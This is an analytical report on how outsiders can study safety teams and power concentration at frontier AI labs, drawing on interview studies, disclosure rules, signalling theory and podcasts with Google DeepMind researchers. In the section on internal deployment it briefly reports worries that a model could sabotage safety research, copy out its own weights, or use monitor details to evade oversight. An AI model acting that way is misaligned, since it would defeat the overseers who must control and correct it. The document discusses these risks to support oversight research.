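# Can safety teams and the concentration of power in frontier AI labs be studied from outside?

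## What would an outsider need to find out, and from what evidence?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its safety teams, whatever the company calls them, are the people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of its own models. Academics, reporters, legislators and regulators want to know how these teams work, whether anyone listens to them, who holds power inside the labs, and whether power is becoming concentrated in a few labs. Nearly all of them have to investigate from outside, without access to the companies' systems or meetings.

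### What safety staff do

Much of the work is alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend and to detect when they don't. Anthropic's web page *Research* describes an alignment team that works to understand the risks of models and keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". An interpretability team studies how models work internally. Anthropic also has a Frontier Red Team (a red team attacks a system on purpose to find its weak points), which tests for dangerous capabilities by examining what models could do in cybersecurity, in biosecurity and when they act on their own.

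Other staff build safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that detect abuse. OpenAI gives part of this job to its Preparedness team. The company's job advert *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes the team's work as predicting what OpenAI's models will be able to do, keeping safeguards matched to the threats, and maintaining the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, and who decides. The role is partly science and partly policy, since whoever takes it must explain to colleagues why an expensive safeguard is worth having.

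The boundaries of these teams are blurry. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the main group at Google DeepMind that works on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Its members used to avoid the everyday priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models, but some now work closely with the Gemini teams and try to get their methods into the product. Anyone who wants to count safety staff has to decide whether to include the Gemini engineers who work alongside them.

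### Why the interesting decisions come early

Labs use their newest models internally before selling them, usually for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model, and even then only a small set of cybersecurity partners received it. Most decisions about a model's safety are made during this period, before outsiders can use it. People inside the company decide what to test, which results count as alarming, how much of the company's code and training machinery the model may touch, and whether to release it at all.

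The interval also carries its own risks. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters, and they may let a model write code or start training runs. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model could misbehave on its own initiative, or that an employee could abuse privileged access. Either could sabotage safety research or the training of the next model, help with a weapon or a large cyberattack, or take a copy of the model out of the lab by copying its weights (the numbers that training produces).

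Outsiders can learn about a public product from user complaints, researchers' tests, and what journalists and competitors write. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces none of this evidence, so outsiders learn about it only when the company chooses to disclose it. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and with drug development, where companies must file trial protocols before testing starts. Private auditors have not filled this gap. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), outside assurance of frontier AI stays largely within narrow technical domains and mostly misses internal use before release.

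Labs have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concedes that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to a competitor, and that details of a monitoring system could help an adversary, or a misaligned model, evade it. It proposes that labs publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. That seems sensible, but most outsiders would see only the summaries.

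### Two senses of power consolidation

Power consolidation can mean that fewer companies decide which advanced AI systems exist and on what terms, or that fewer people inside a lab decide what it does. Rose Hadshar describes both in an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi posted. Organisations with better AI could use their lead to gain control over what gets built, how it is deployed and who benefits. Within one organisation, leaders could lay off employees and replace them with AI systems loyal to a small group at the top.

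An outsider would need to find out how concentrated power is both among labs and inside each one, because power can be concentrated at one level and dispersed at the other. Ten evenly matched labs could each be controlled by their founder, while a single dominant lab could have a strong board and an independent safety team. Market shares and computing capacity are evidence about concentration among labs. For concentration inside a lab, the evidence is voting rights, charters and the standing of the safety team.

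They may also reinforce each other. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe how a company that uses AI to automate its own AI research could pull further and further ahead of its competitors and gain power without anyone outside noticing. This is a scenario, not an observation, and they acknowledge a significant information gap about how labs use AI internally. The scenario is still a reason to investigate, because if the danger lies in a build-up that nobody detects, outsiders' limited knowledge is part of the problem.

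### Five questions about a safety team

"Team dynamics" is too vague to investigate, so it helps to split it into five questions, ordered from easiest to hardest to answer from outside.

An outsider would need to find out which safety teams exist. Job adverts are good evidence, because a company has little reason to recruit for a team it does not have. OpenAI's Preparedness advert, for example, names the team, places it within a larger organisation called Safety Systems and states the pay. But an organisation chart is easy to misread. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future, smarter-than-human AI under control. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI said its research teams would take up the work, and that Google and Meta had defended similar reorganisations by arguing that safety belongs throughout a company.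 Critics answered that only a dedicated team secures resources and a say in decisions. Shah and Farquhar report that safety work has spread across teams at Google as well. Their own team did much of the frontier safety work two years ago, and now a great many teams share it. They present this as growth, and it may well be, but an outsider would struggle to tell growth from dilution.

An outsider would need to find out what resources the safety teams get. Staff and money matter, but the most telling sign is the share of the lab's computing power that goes to safety work, because experiments on large models need a lot of it and every other team wants it too. When Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team, left OpenAI, one of his complaints was too little computing power. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose what share of their internal computing goes to the models that do sensitive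 work inside the company, but that figure would not show the safety team's share separately.

An outsider would need to find out what the safety teams have the authority to decide. The evidence would be a clause in a safety framework or company charter that names who must approve a release. Job descriptions are weaker evidence. OpenAI's advert, for example, gives Preparedness the task of setting targets for safeguards and "partnering with other staff to achieve these targets", which a team can do without any power to stop a launch. Formal authority, the right to decide on paper, also differs from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

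An outsider would need to find out whether decision-makers follow the safety teams' advice, which requires a dated warning to compare with a dated decision. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a strong case that this question matters. They dismiss talk of AI apocalypse as a distraction, but they read the history of industrial disasters as a history of known hazards on which nobody acted. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. A safety team could be large, well funded and formally powerful and still have its warnings ignored. The question is hard to answer because warnings are usually private, and a warning that works may leave no public trace, since the dangerous release never happens.

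An outsider would need to find out why people act as they do. A manager may overrule a safety objection because the evidence is weak, because a competitor is about to launch, or because nobody likes the person who raised it. Kroll and colleagues list "no bad news" cultures, permanent rush, and incentives to perform risk management as an end in itself among the preconditions of disaster. *Organization Matters* (2025), which draws on interviews with 17 practitioners who build, test or moderate generative AI, starts from a similar concern that organisational dynamics can distort red teaming or make it less effective. An outsider could look for evidence of motive in how behaviour changes when incentives change, for instance when a bonus stops depending on a launch date. Motives would still have to be inferred, and people are often wrong about their own.

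### The evidence, in order of the lab's control

The sources that might answer these questions differ most in how much the lab controls what outsiders see. The table lists them from most lab control to least.

| Kind of evidence | What the lab controls |
|---|---|
| Announcements, team pages, job adverts, safety frameworks | Subject, wording and timing |
| Podcasts and public statements by leaders and staff | Usually who speaks and on what topics, less so each answer |
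| Reports that the law requires | Wording and most of the content, but not whether to file |
| Findings of outside evaluators whom the lab admits | Access, scope and often the terms of publication |
| Counts that outsiders make from staff profiles, papers and market data | Some of the raw traces, but not the counting |
| Confidential interviews with current staff | The contracts and careers of those who talk, but not their answers |
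| Accounts by people who have left | Any contract terms that still bind them |
| Leaks and whistleblower disclosures | Little beyond deterrence |
| Documents under subpoena (a legal order to hand them over) | What staff wrote and kept, and the legal objections |

The table is in rough order, and the lab is less able to leave out embarrassing details from the sources further down. The order does not rank sources by accuracy. A job advert is at the top but is still decent evidence that a team exists, and an email made public by court order may come from someone who misunderstood the meeting.

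Legally required reports are easy to overrate. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models, and must report on the risks of that use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the company writes these reports, and Kwon and Casper note that officials receive confidential summaries, not the underlying test data. They add that the law provides no independent means of verification and doesn't define key terms, such as what counts as using a model "extensively" within the company. The law also affects evidence lower in the table, because SB 53 protects certain whistleblowing employees, while Kwon and Casper find no such protection in New York's otherwise similar RAISE Act. An employee's willingness to come forward may therefore depend on which state's law applies.

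Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab for a time, can see much that no public document contains, but only if the lab lets them in. Interviewers don't need the lab's permission, but they have to protect the people who talk to them. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers promised researchers anonymity and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes. The participant list has entries such as "Frontier AI Company" and "Research Scientist", so readers cannot tell how many participants worked at the same lab or whether any of them was close to a safety decision.

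### Three obstacles

Selection bias occurs when the people or documents that outsiders can see differ systematically from those they cannot. It can make a lab look better or worse than it is. Staff whom a company sends onto podcasts are probably happier than average, while people who resign in public are probably unhappier. Court documents come from disputes, so they overrepresent periods when colleagues were in conflict. Anonymity makes it safer to talk, but the sample still consists of people who chose to volunteer. A larger sample does not remove the bias if everyone in it was selected the same way.

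An outsider would also need to know the speaker's incentives. In its advert for the Preparedness post, OpenAI offers a salary of $325,000 plus equity, a stake in the company. An employee with equity stands to lose money if frank criticism lowers the company's value. A former employee may have a grievance or a competing start-up. These incentives don't make what they say false, but they do affect how much weight it deserves.

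The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a waiter praises the fish on 98 days out of 100 when it is fresh and on 80 days out of 100 when it is stale, and warns diners off it on the rest. His praise has a ratio of 98 to 80, or about 1.2, so a diner who began at even odds should now think the fish is about 55 per cent likely to be fresh. A warning is ten times as likely when the fish is stale (20 days in 100) as when it is fresh (2 in 100), so it should take her from even odds to about 91 per cent sure that the fish is stale. A lab's announcement that it takes safety seriously is weak evidence, like the waiter's praise, because labs with strong safety teams and labs with weak ones would both make it.

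A diner can taste the fish, but outsiders who study a lab mostly have no such check against the truth. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circularity, in which oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. Investigators sometimes establish what happened, as they did after the Challenger disaster, but usually because something has gone badly wrong, which reintroduces selection bias. Without a check against the truth, nobody can look up how often labs with weak safety teams issue reassuring statements. Any likelihood ratio for evidence about a lab is therefore an estimate, and anyone who relies on one should give its rough value and explain why they chose it.

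## What can interviews with staff reveal about safety teams?

Social scientists have interviewed staff at technology companies for years, mostly about "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. The literature is now large, but little of it is known to draw on interviews with staff at frontier labs.

### The research on responsible AI

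*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields for terms such as "fairness", "ethics", "safety" and "red teaming", and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that drew on interviews, surveys, workshops or similar work with people who build AI in industry. They excluded papers that only tested a tool, and papers whose participants all worked in universities or the public sector. All nine reviewers have published studies that meet these criteria, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field from the inside but are partly assessing their own work.

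Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each, or nearly 3,000 interviews in total. Twenty-eight studies used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go. Most of what the field knows about responsible AI is therefore what staff have chosen to tell researchers.

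More than 120 of the studies mention that companies prioritise other AI development over responsible AI. Staff describe understaffed teams, evaluations rushed to fit a product team's schedule, and leaders who push back when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch. Some companies have set up review boards, but Deng and colleagues find that these are rare and often lack clear authority. Studies from 2023 onwards also describe progress, with dedicated jobs and standard procedures in place of the lone enthusiasts described in earlier studies.

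Even a count of 120 probably has only a modest likelihood ratio, because staff in almost any support function will say they need more people and time, and many would say so even at a company that funded them well. A complaint is better evidence when it is specific enough to be proved wrong, such as a claim that nobody on the team can require a change before launch.

Deng and colleagues do not report how many of the 161 studies in their review covered frontier labs, and readers might not be able to count them because some studies disguise the employer. The review notes that most existing studies concern older kinds of machine learning, not generative AI, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places for future research. Whether the findings apply to frontier labs is a matter of judgement. Launch pressure very likely exists there too, because frontier labs compete to release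 models. It is less certain that formal authority is also weak there, since a frontier lab's safety framework may give someone the right to block a release.

### What ethics staff said about authority and risk

Two older studies show what such interviews can reveal. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Most were in the United States, and their jobs ranged from law and human resources to engineering and product management. The researchers excluded anyone whose role was purely research, which would rule out much of a frontier lab's alignment team.

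More than half of the 26 interviewees worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it in their own time, outside their official jobs. They mostly described employers who acted only when the press or a regulator pushed them. Some took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out. Volunteers who investigated possible bias in models being prepared for launch sometimes risked their own promotion. When Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a conference workshop, participants recommended, among other things, giving people at several levels of a company veto power, which suggests that few had it.

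Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the others refused, citing non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns, and four interviewees declined to be recorded. The interviewees' employers had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. OpenAI and Anthropic were far smaller at the time, so they are very unlikely to have been included.

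These ethics staff could advise product teams but generally could not make them change anything before a launch. One former engineer said that no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of somebody's product. Staff relied on persuasion instead. One of them told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product, and very rarely used words such as "fairness" or "ethics". This persuasion depended on relationships that reorganisations kept breaking up, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Staff could also face considerable personal risk. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that he would have to report a problem just before or after a launch, with nothing to protect him. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for colleagues from marginalised groups.

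Ali and colleagues also talked to people outside the ethics teams. A director at a large company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that such problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it deserves more weight than another complaint from an ethics team, because product managers have no obvious reason to exaggerate how little influence ethics staff have.

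Later research mostly agrees, but the review of 161 studies includes both of these studies, so it is not independent confirmation. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers better support because it used a different method, observing about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. The organisation's governance team had produced templates, workflows and training, but in the project meetings that team was invited to, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One project team filled in the assessment templates afterwards, purely to show clients that it had complied.

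Nahar and colleagues point out that earlier research had concentrated on "champions", people who already cared about responsible AI. Because of this selection bias, the interviews can show the champions' frustration but reveal little about the colleagues who ignored them, or why. Observation also has limits. The researchers saw one organisation, attended meetings but not the day-to-day work, and relied on notes because they could not record.

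*Organization Matters*, a 2025 study of organisational dynamics in red teaming, covers work closer to that of a frontier lab's safety team. But its 17 interviews are too few to show how often organisations distort the testing, and the participants may work under quite different conditions from a team with a formal role in a lab's safety framework.

### Interviews with frontier-lab researchers

One study certainly reached frontier labs, but it was not about safety teams. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers in August and September 2025 whether AI would do AI research by itself, and what would follow. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and the rest came from universities, other companies and non-profits. The sample is large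 for this subject, since two earlier interview studies on AI that does AI research had eight and five participants.

The researchers found seven participants by searching for papers on the topic and eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The researchers asked early participants to suggest people who would disagree with them, a sensible precaution against hearing from only one circle of friends. None of these routes led specifically to safety teams.

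To protect participants, Field and colleagues used pseudonyms, described employers only by type and let participants review their quotations before publication. They also promised to delete the anonymised transcripts after the research. But they named one doctoral student's university in an appendix, though they had left it out of the list of participants. This may do little harm at a university with many doctoral students, but a similar slip could identify a member of a six-person safety team.

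Participants mainly predicted that the labs would keep their best models internal. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. The results section gives a lower figure for models capable of AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, and the lower one is safer to use because the results section explains what it counts. In 12 interviews, participants gave competitive advantage as a reason for keeping models internal, since a lab that sells such a model also speeds up its rivals. In 10, they cited scarce computing power, which a lab might prefer to use for its own research.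 In 10, they mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason for release.

Anthropic's early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview partly fits the prediction. Working at a lab may make someone better at predicting what labs will do, but their prediction is still not a first-hand account of a decision.

The abstract also lists power concentration among the concerns that participants raised most often, but the results section records it in only 6 of the 25 interviews. The worry that automated research would amplify every other risk came up in 18, and the worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17. Those who raised power concentration meant power among labs, companies or nations, and one former lab researcher feared that whoever automated research first would gain permanent control over the future of AI. The interviews show why informed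 people worry about this, but they do not measure how concentrated power is.

The study's first author devised the themes in the interview answers, and no second person checked them. Claude then assigned participants to the categories behind the study's charts. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the labs under discussion, so a lab's own model classified opinions about labs. There is no sign that this skewed the results, but having a person check a sample of the transcripts would have taken little effort.

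Field and colleagues learned mostly about what people inside the labs discuss. All the participants from frontier companies said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and one said that leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. This is useful evidence that the subject is not taboo, but weak evidence that a safety team has real authority, because leaders could encourage discussion whether they listen to their safety staff or overrule them.

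### How much the missing answers matter

In the study, 20 of the 25 people interviewed (80 per cent) called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The share among all 182 people invited could be very different, because nobody knows what the other 157 think.

The share among everyone invited is 11 per cent (20 out of 182) if none of the 157 holds the view, and 97 per cent (177 out of 182) if all of them do. If *q* is the proportion of the 157 who hold it, the share is (20 + 157*q*) / 182. The data contain no information about *q*, so any narrower range requires an assumption about it.

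| Assumption about the other 157 people | Share of all 182 who hold the view |
|---|---|
| None | 11% to 97% |
| They hold it no more often than the 25 do | 11% to 80% |
| They hold it no more often than the 25 do, and at least half as often | 46% to 80% |
| They differ from the 25 only by chance | Roughly 60% to 90% |

People may accept or decline an interview for reasons connected with their views, so it is hard to defend the assumption that the 157 differ from the 25 only by chance. Field and colleagues say that their sampling was not random, and they make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

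It is more plausible that the 157 hold the view no more often than the 25. The interviews were about automated AI research, and people who think a subject is urgent are more likely to spend an hour discussing it. But this assumption could also be wrong. The researchers sought out critics, and a sceptic who has published an objection may be glad to repeat it. Some of the most worried people may work at labs and stay silent because of confidentiality agreements.

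The assumption that the 157 hold the view at least half as often as the 25 is a guess, but it helps show how much agreement a conclusion needs. For a majority of everyone invited to hold the view, 72 of the other 157, or about 46 per cent, would have to share it. A reader who finds that likely can conclude that a majority holds the view, but that conclusion would rest on a belief from outside the study.

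Without assumptions, only more answers can narrow the range, because its width equals the share of people whose views are missing. Here that share is 157 out of 182, or 86 percentage points. If the researchers had emailed one question to everyone who did not take part and 60 had replied, the width would have fallen only to 53 points. Nobody can calculate the range for frontier-lab staff alone, because the paper does not give the number of lab employees among the 182.

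All this matters much less for claims that something happened than for claims about how common an opinion is. If a credible witness describes a meeting at which a manager overruled the safety team, 157 refusals elsewhere do not make the account less likely to be true. An outsider who wants to know whether decision-makers follow a safety team's advice can learn more from a few people who attended the relevant meetings than from a large sample of opinions.

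### Two ways round a closed door

Researchers in other fields have faced institutions that would not let them in. In the early 1980s, more than thirty companies refused to let the sociologist Robert Jackall study how their managers think about right and wrong. He eventually got into a textile company, a chemical company and a public relations firm, with help from personal contacts and a blander description of his project. For *Moral Mazes* (1988) he interviewed well over a hundred managers, some repeatedly.

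Jackall also interviewed whistleblowers from other companies and put their cases to the managers he was studying. One whistleblower, an accountant, had uncovered financial irregularities, pressed the matter with his superiors and lost his job. Many managers thought he had been foolish. Jackall learned from their reactions about the unwritten rules of corporate life, such as not forcing a superior to know something he would rather not know. If he had asked the managers directly about ethics, they would probably have given the company's official answer.

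This technique would suit frontier labs. An interviewer could describe a documented dispute at one lab and ask staff at another who had behaved well, who had behaved badly and what would have happened where they work. Staff could answer without revealing anything confidential about their own employer. Two weaknesses of Jackall's method would also carry over. He relied mainly on managers' accounts and often had to reconstruct decisions from them. He also disguised the companies, so readers cannot check his version against anyone else's.

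The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson faced a stricter barrier in the late 1980s, when he studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. He had no security clearance, so he could not watch the scientists do secret work, observe a classified meeting or follow an argument over a particular weapon. Instead, he moved to Livermore, got to know laboratory staff at church and socially, and interviewed them at length. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes how they became comfortable with making weapons, how secrecy affected their families, and how taking part in nuclear tests gave young designers standing among their colleagues.

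A researcher in San Francisco could try something similar, because AI researchers go to the same conferences and many know one another from the same training programmes. This would be a good way to learn what earns a safety researcher respect and whether colleagues admire or avoid someone who delays a launch, but a poor way to find out who approved a model. It also creates an ethical problem that a formal interview avoids, since people at a party have not agreed to be research subjects. Reporters also get information from organisations that are closed to outsiders, and they often have documents to compare with what their sources tell them. Neither Jackall nor Gusterson could count on having such documents.

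### What a better study would do

A better study would start from a decision, such as whether to release a particular model, and then find the people involved. The researchers would separately ask a member of the safety team, a product manager and someone who took part in the approval who raised a concern, on what date, and what changed afterwards. They could be fairly confident about points on which the accounts agree, and they could also learn from disagreements, as when the director dismissed the kind of problem that ethics staff were struggling to get anyone to take seriously.

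It would also match current staff with former staff from the same team, at a similar level and from around the same time. Current employees have a salary and equity to protect, while former employees may have a grievance or a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company. Since these pressures mostly favour different accounts, a fact that both groups agree on is unlikely to result from either group's incentives. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current and four former lab employees, which is too few for this, and did not try to match them.

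Matching after the event is flawed because people who leave differ from those who stay, and they may remember their old job differently once they have gone. Repeated interviews would help, and they are feasible. Deng and colleagues report that Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. At a frontier lab, three years between interviews would be far too long, and every few months would be better. Researchers could then record what people expected before a decision and compare it with what they said afterwards. Some participants would resign between interviews, as several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had done within a year. Their earlier answers would already be on record, so a reader could see whether their account changed when they left.

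The hardest part is protecting people on small teams. Suppose a lab has 12 people who test models for biological risks. The phrase "a senior member of the team" might fit four of them, but only one if the next sentence shows that the speaker is a woman. Removing her name would not protect her then. Colleagues can also recognise her from an anecdote or turn of phrase that would mean nothing to an outsider, and she has most reason to fear being identified by colleagues and managers. Interviewing several people about one decision makes them easier to identify, because everyone who attended a meeting knows who else was there.

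Researchers can reduce the risk of identifying participants by checking each combination of details against the size of the team and printing only those that fit several people. They can also group similar roles from different labs under one description, leave out participant numbers that let readers connect quotations, and wait to publish until the decision discussed is no longer sensitive. Participants should see their quotations in context before anyone else, since they know better than the researcher what would identify them.

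Each of these measures makes the study harder to check. If quotations from the same person aren't linked, readers can't tell whether three damning remarks came from three people or one. Researchers could let an independent academic see the sources' identities in confidence and confirm how many witnesses support each claim and how close they were to the decision. Evaluators who work inside a lab face a similar problem and need a rule about publishing what staff tell them. Even with these precautions, some testimony will identify its source to anyone on the team. Researchers should leave it out unless the source agrees to take the risk, no matter how strong the evidence is.

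## How far can podcasts and public statements be trusted?

Lab leaders and safety staff now give long podcast interviews, sign open letters and make promises about what their companies will do. They usually speak under their own names, so outsiders can judge whether they were in a position to know. But their employers are listening too, and it is hard to tell whether the speakers would have said anything different if the truth were different.

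### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it is false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. In their model, a sender knows a fact, and a receiver chooses an action after hearing the sender's message. The receiver wants the action to match the fact, while the sender wants it shifted by a fixed amount, called the bias, which both of them know.

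Suppose a lab employee knows how safe a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and outsiders initially think every score is equally likely. She wants them to believe the model is 10 points safer than it is. She cannot credibly report the exact score, because outsiders would expect her to inflate it, but she can make a vague statement that they have reason to believe. In the most informative equilibrium, she says "we have concerns" if the score is below 30 and "it is safe" if it is above 30. Outsiders then estimate the score as the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If the true score is exactly 30, she wants them to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At any other score, the honest message brings their estimate closer to the one she wants than the other message would.

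More generally, if *b* is the bias as a fraction of the whole scale, *n* different messages can be credible only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. A bias of 2 points allows five messages. A bias of 25 points or more allows only one, which carries no information, so outsiders should ignore what she says. Nobody can measure a real lab's bias this precisely, but the model explains why vague reassurance may be the most that a speaker with a stake in the outcome can credibly convey, even when she is telling the truth.

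### Costly signals and a short test

A costly signal is an act or statement that would take too much money or effort to fake. In the classic example, from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a degree can show employers that someone is able, even if it taught her nothing, as long as less able people find it harder to get. A lab that holds back a finished model for a month gives up revenue, which is some evidence that it takes a risk seriously. If the model wasn't ready anyway, the lab gave up no revenue by waiting, so the delay isn't evidence that it takes the risk seriously.

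These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any statement. The first is who the audience is, because the bias depends on it. A lab wants investors to think its models are powerful, regulators to think they are under control, and recruits to think that safety staff have influence. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a public statement can be more credible than a private one if the speaker wants to mislead two audiences in opposite directions. What a lab tells investors is therefore worth comparing with what it tells legislators.

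It also helps to ask what a speaker risks by making a false statement. An employee who describes a meeting on a podcast knows that everyone who attended can hear her and could contradict her. Statements against the speaker's interest are normally more believable, but with AI it is harder to tell which statements those are, because a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful. Finally, a listener should ask whether anyone can check the statement, and by what date, because a checkable claim puts the speaker's reputation at risk even before anyone checks it.

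### What two safety researchers said about getting their way

Two interviews with serving staff at Google DeepMind show what a long conversation can add to a press release. Rob Wiblin conducted both for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, including on AI safety. On 17 and 21 July 2025 he interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team. On 4 December 2025 he interviewed Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager and the head of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team.

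Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had been badly wrong to assume a company would already be doing any safety work that made money and would block any that didn't. Large companies generally have nobody whose whole job is looking for overlooked improvements, so a safety team can get things done that no one else would have started, as long as no one objects. Changing the product is much harder. The people who decide what goes into a model want to know whether a technique solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse in other ways, what it costs to run, and how much engineering it needs.

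Outsiders tend to forget the engineering involved in getting a technique adopted. A technique that alters a model's internal calculations may meet resistance even if it needs very little extra computing power, because many other teams depend on the same code. A filter that only reads the model's output is easier to get accepted. Nanda's team therefore looks for colleagues who want the same tool for a different reason, and offers them finished code instead of asking busy engineers to write it.

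A few senior people deal with the rest of the company while the others supply them with evidence. Nanda attributes Shah's influence largely to his reputation as a trusted technical adviser, and thinks the safety team should call out exaggerated warnings so that people listen to the serious ones. He also values safety frameworks because they create "managed crises". For example, Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning about its ability to help with cyberattacks. Nanda says this created a lot of interest in safeguards before the model reached the level at which Google had said they would be needed.

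In the highlights that Wiblin posted, Shah explains why so few changes get through. Google has to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to competence in many languages, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of them. He believes the company cares, but thinks outsiders should treat it as if it were "apathetic" and spell out exactly what they want done and why it won't harm anything else. He says his team now needs people to implement obvious ideas more than it needs people to search for the ideal one.

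Wiblin then asked whether such a fragile process would also make it hard to respond to new safety problems. Shah conceded that it would to some extent. He said the company had many ways to improve safety but could pursue only a few at a time, though filters outside the model were quicker to change. A press release would probably not include that admission. It passes the test fairly well, because it does not flatter his employer and his colleagues would know if it were false. But it also gives the company an excuse for moving slowly.

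Both men mostly describe persuasion, as did the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. Shah does mention something closer to a veto. He says that before every launch, staff test whether the model will do things such as help to write a suicide note or incite violence, and the company won't launch it if the results are bad enough. How much this limits the company depends on who decides what counts as bad enough.

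The two accounts agree, but one man reports to the other, so their agreement is weak corroboration. Wiblin also relayed a more pessimistic view from Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models. She thought technical people who join labs to influence big decisions spend most of their time on research and often lack the skills for internal politics. Nanda granted there was some truth in this.

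### What the microphone leaves out

Neither interview was hostile. Wiblin introduced Nanda as "legendary", and Nanda said a careers call with 80,000 Hours had helped him into the field. Wiblin drew some of his topics from notes Nanda had written for the episode, and Nanda said he had prepared with several hours of dictation. Before explaining how large organisations work, Nanda said his remarks had nothing to do with DeepMind specifically. Both guests talked about recruitment, and people who hope to recruit have a reason to make their team sound effective.

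Everything a guest says may be true, but the larger problem is what gets left out. A host may skip a question that seems too awkward, or a company may prefer not to put a particular colleague forward for an interview. Communications staff may also brief a guest beforehand or ask for cuts afterwards, and listeners usually can't find out whether they did.

Podcasts record what people believed on a given date, which is valuable because nobody can revise those beliefs later. In December 2025, Shah's median estimate was that researchers would be able to monitor models by reading their written reasoning for another four or five years. Many people in the field expected a shorter period. If the method fails in 2027, his estimate will look too optimistic, and listeners can give his next one less weight.

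### The precedent of Kremlinology

During the Cold War, Soviet leaders argued in secret and published only what they had agreed on. So Western analysts studied where officials stood on Lenin's mausoleum during parades, the order in which newspapers listed them, and which slogans appeared or vanished. This became known as Kremlinology.

Close reading of communist propaganda had some successes. In 1955 Myron Rush, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, noticed that *Pravda* had begun to capitalise Nikita Khrushchev's title of First Secretary, and correctly took it as a sign that Khrushchev was winning the struggle to succeed Stalin. Donald Zagoria's *The Sino-Soviet Conflict* (1962) traced the growing split between Moscow and Beijing through small differences in what each side published about doctrine. Harold Ford, a former CIA officer who later reviewed the agency's record, found that analysts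 who read the propaganda closely had detected the split early, and that many colleagues had refused to believe them.

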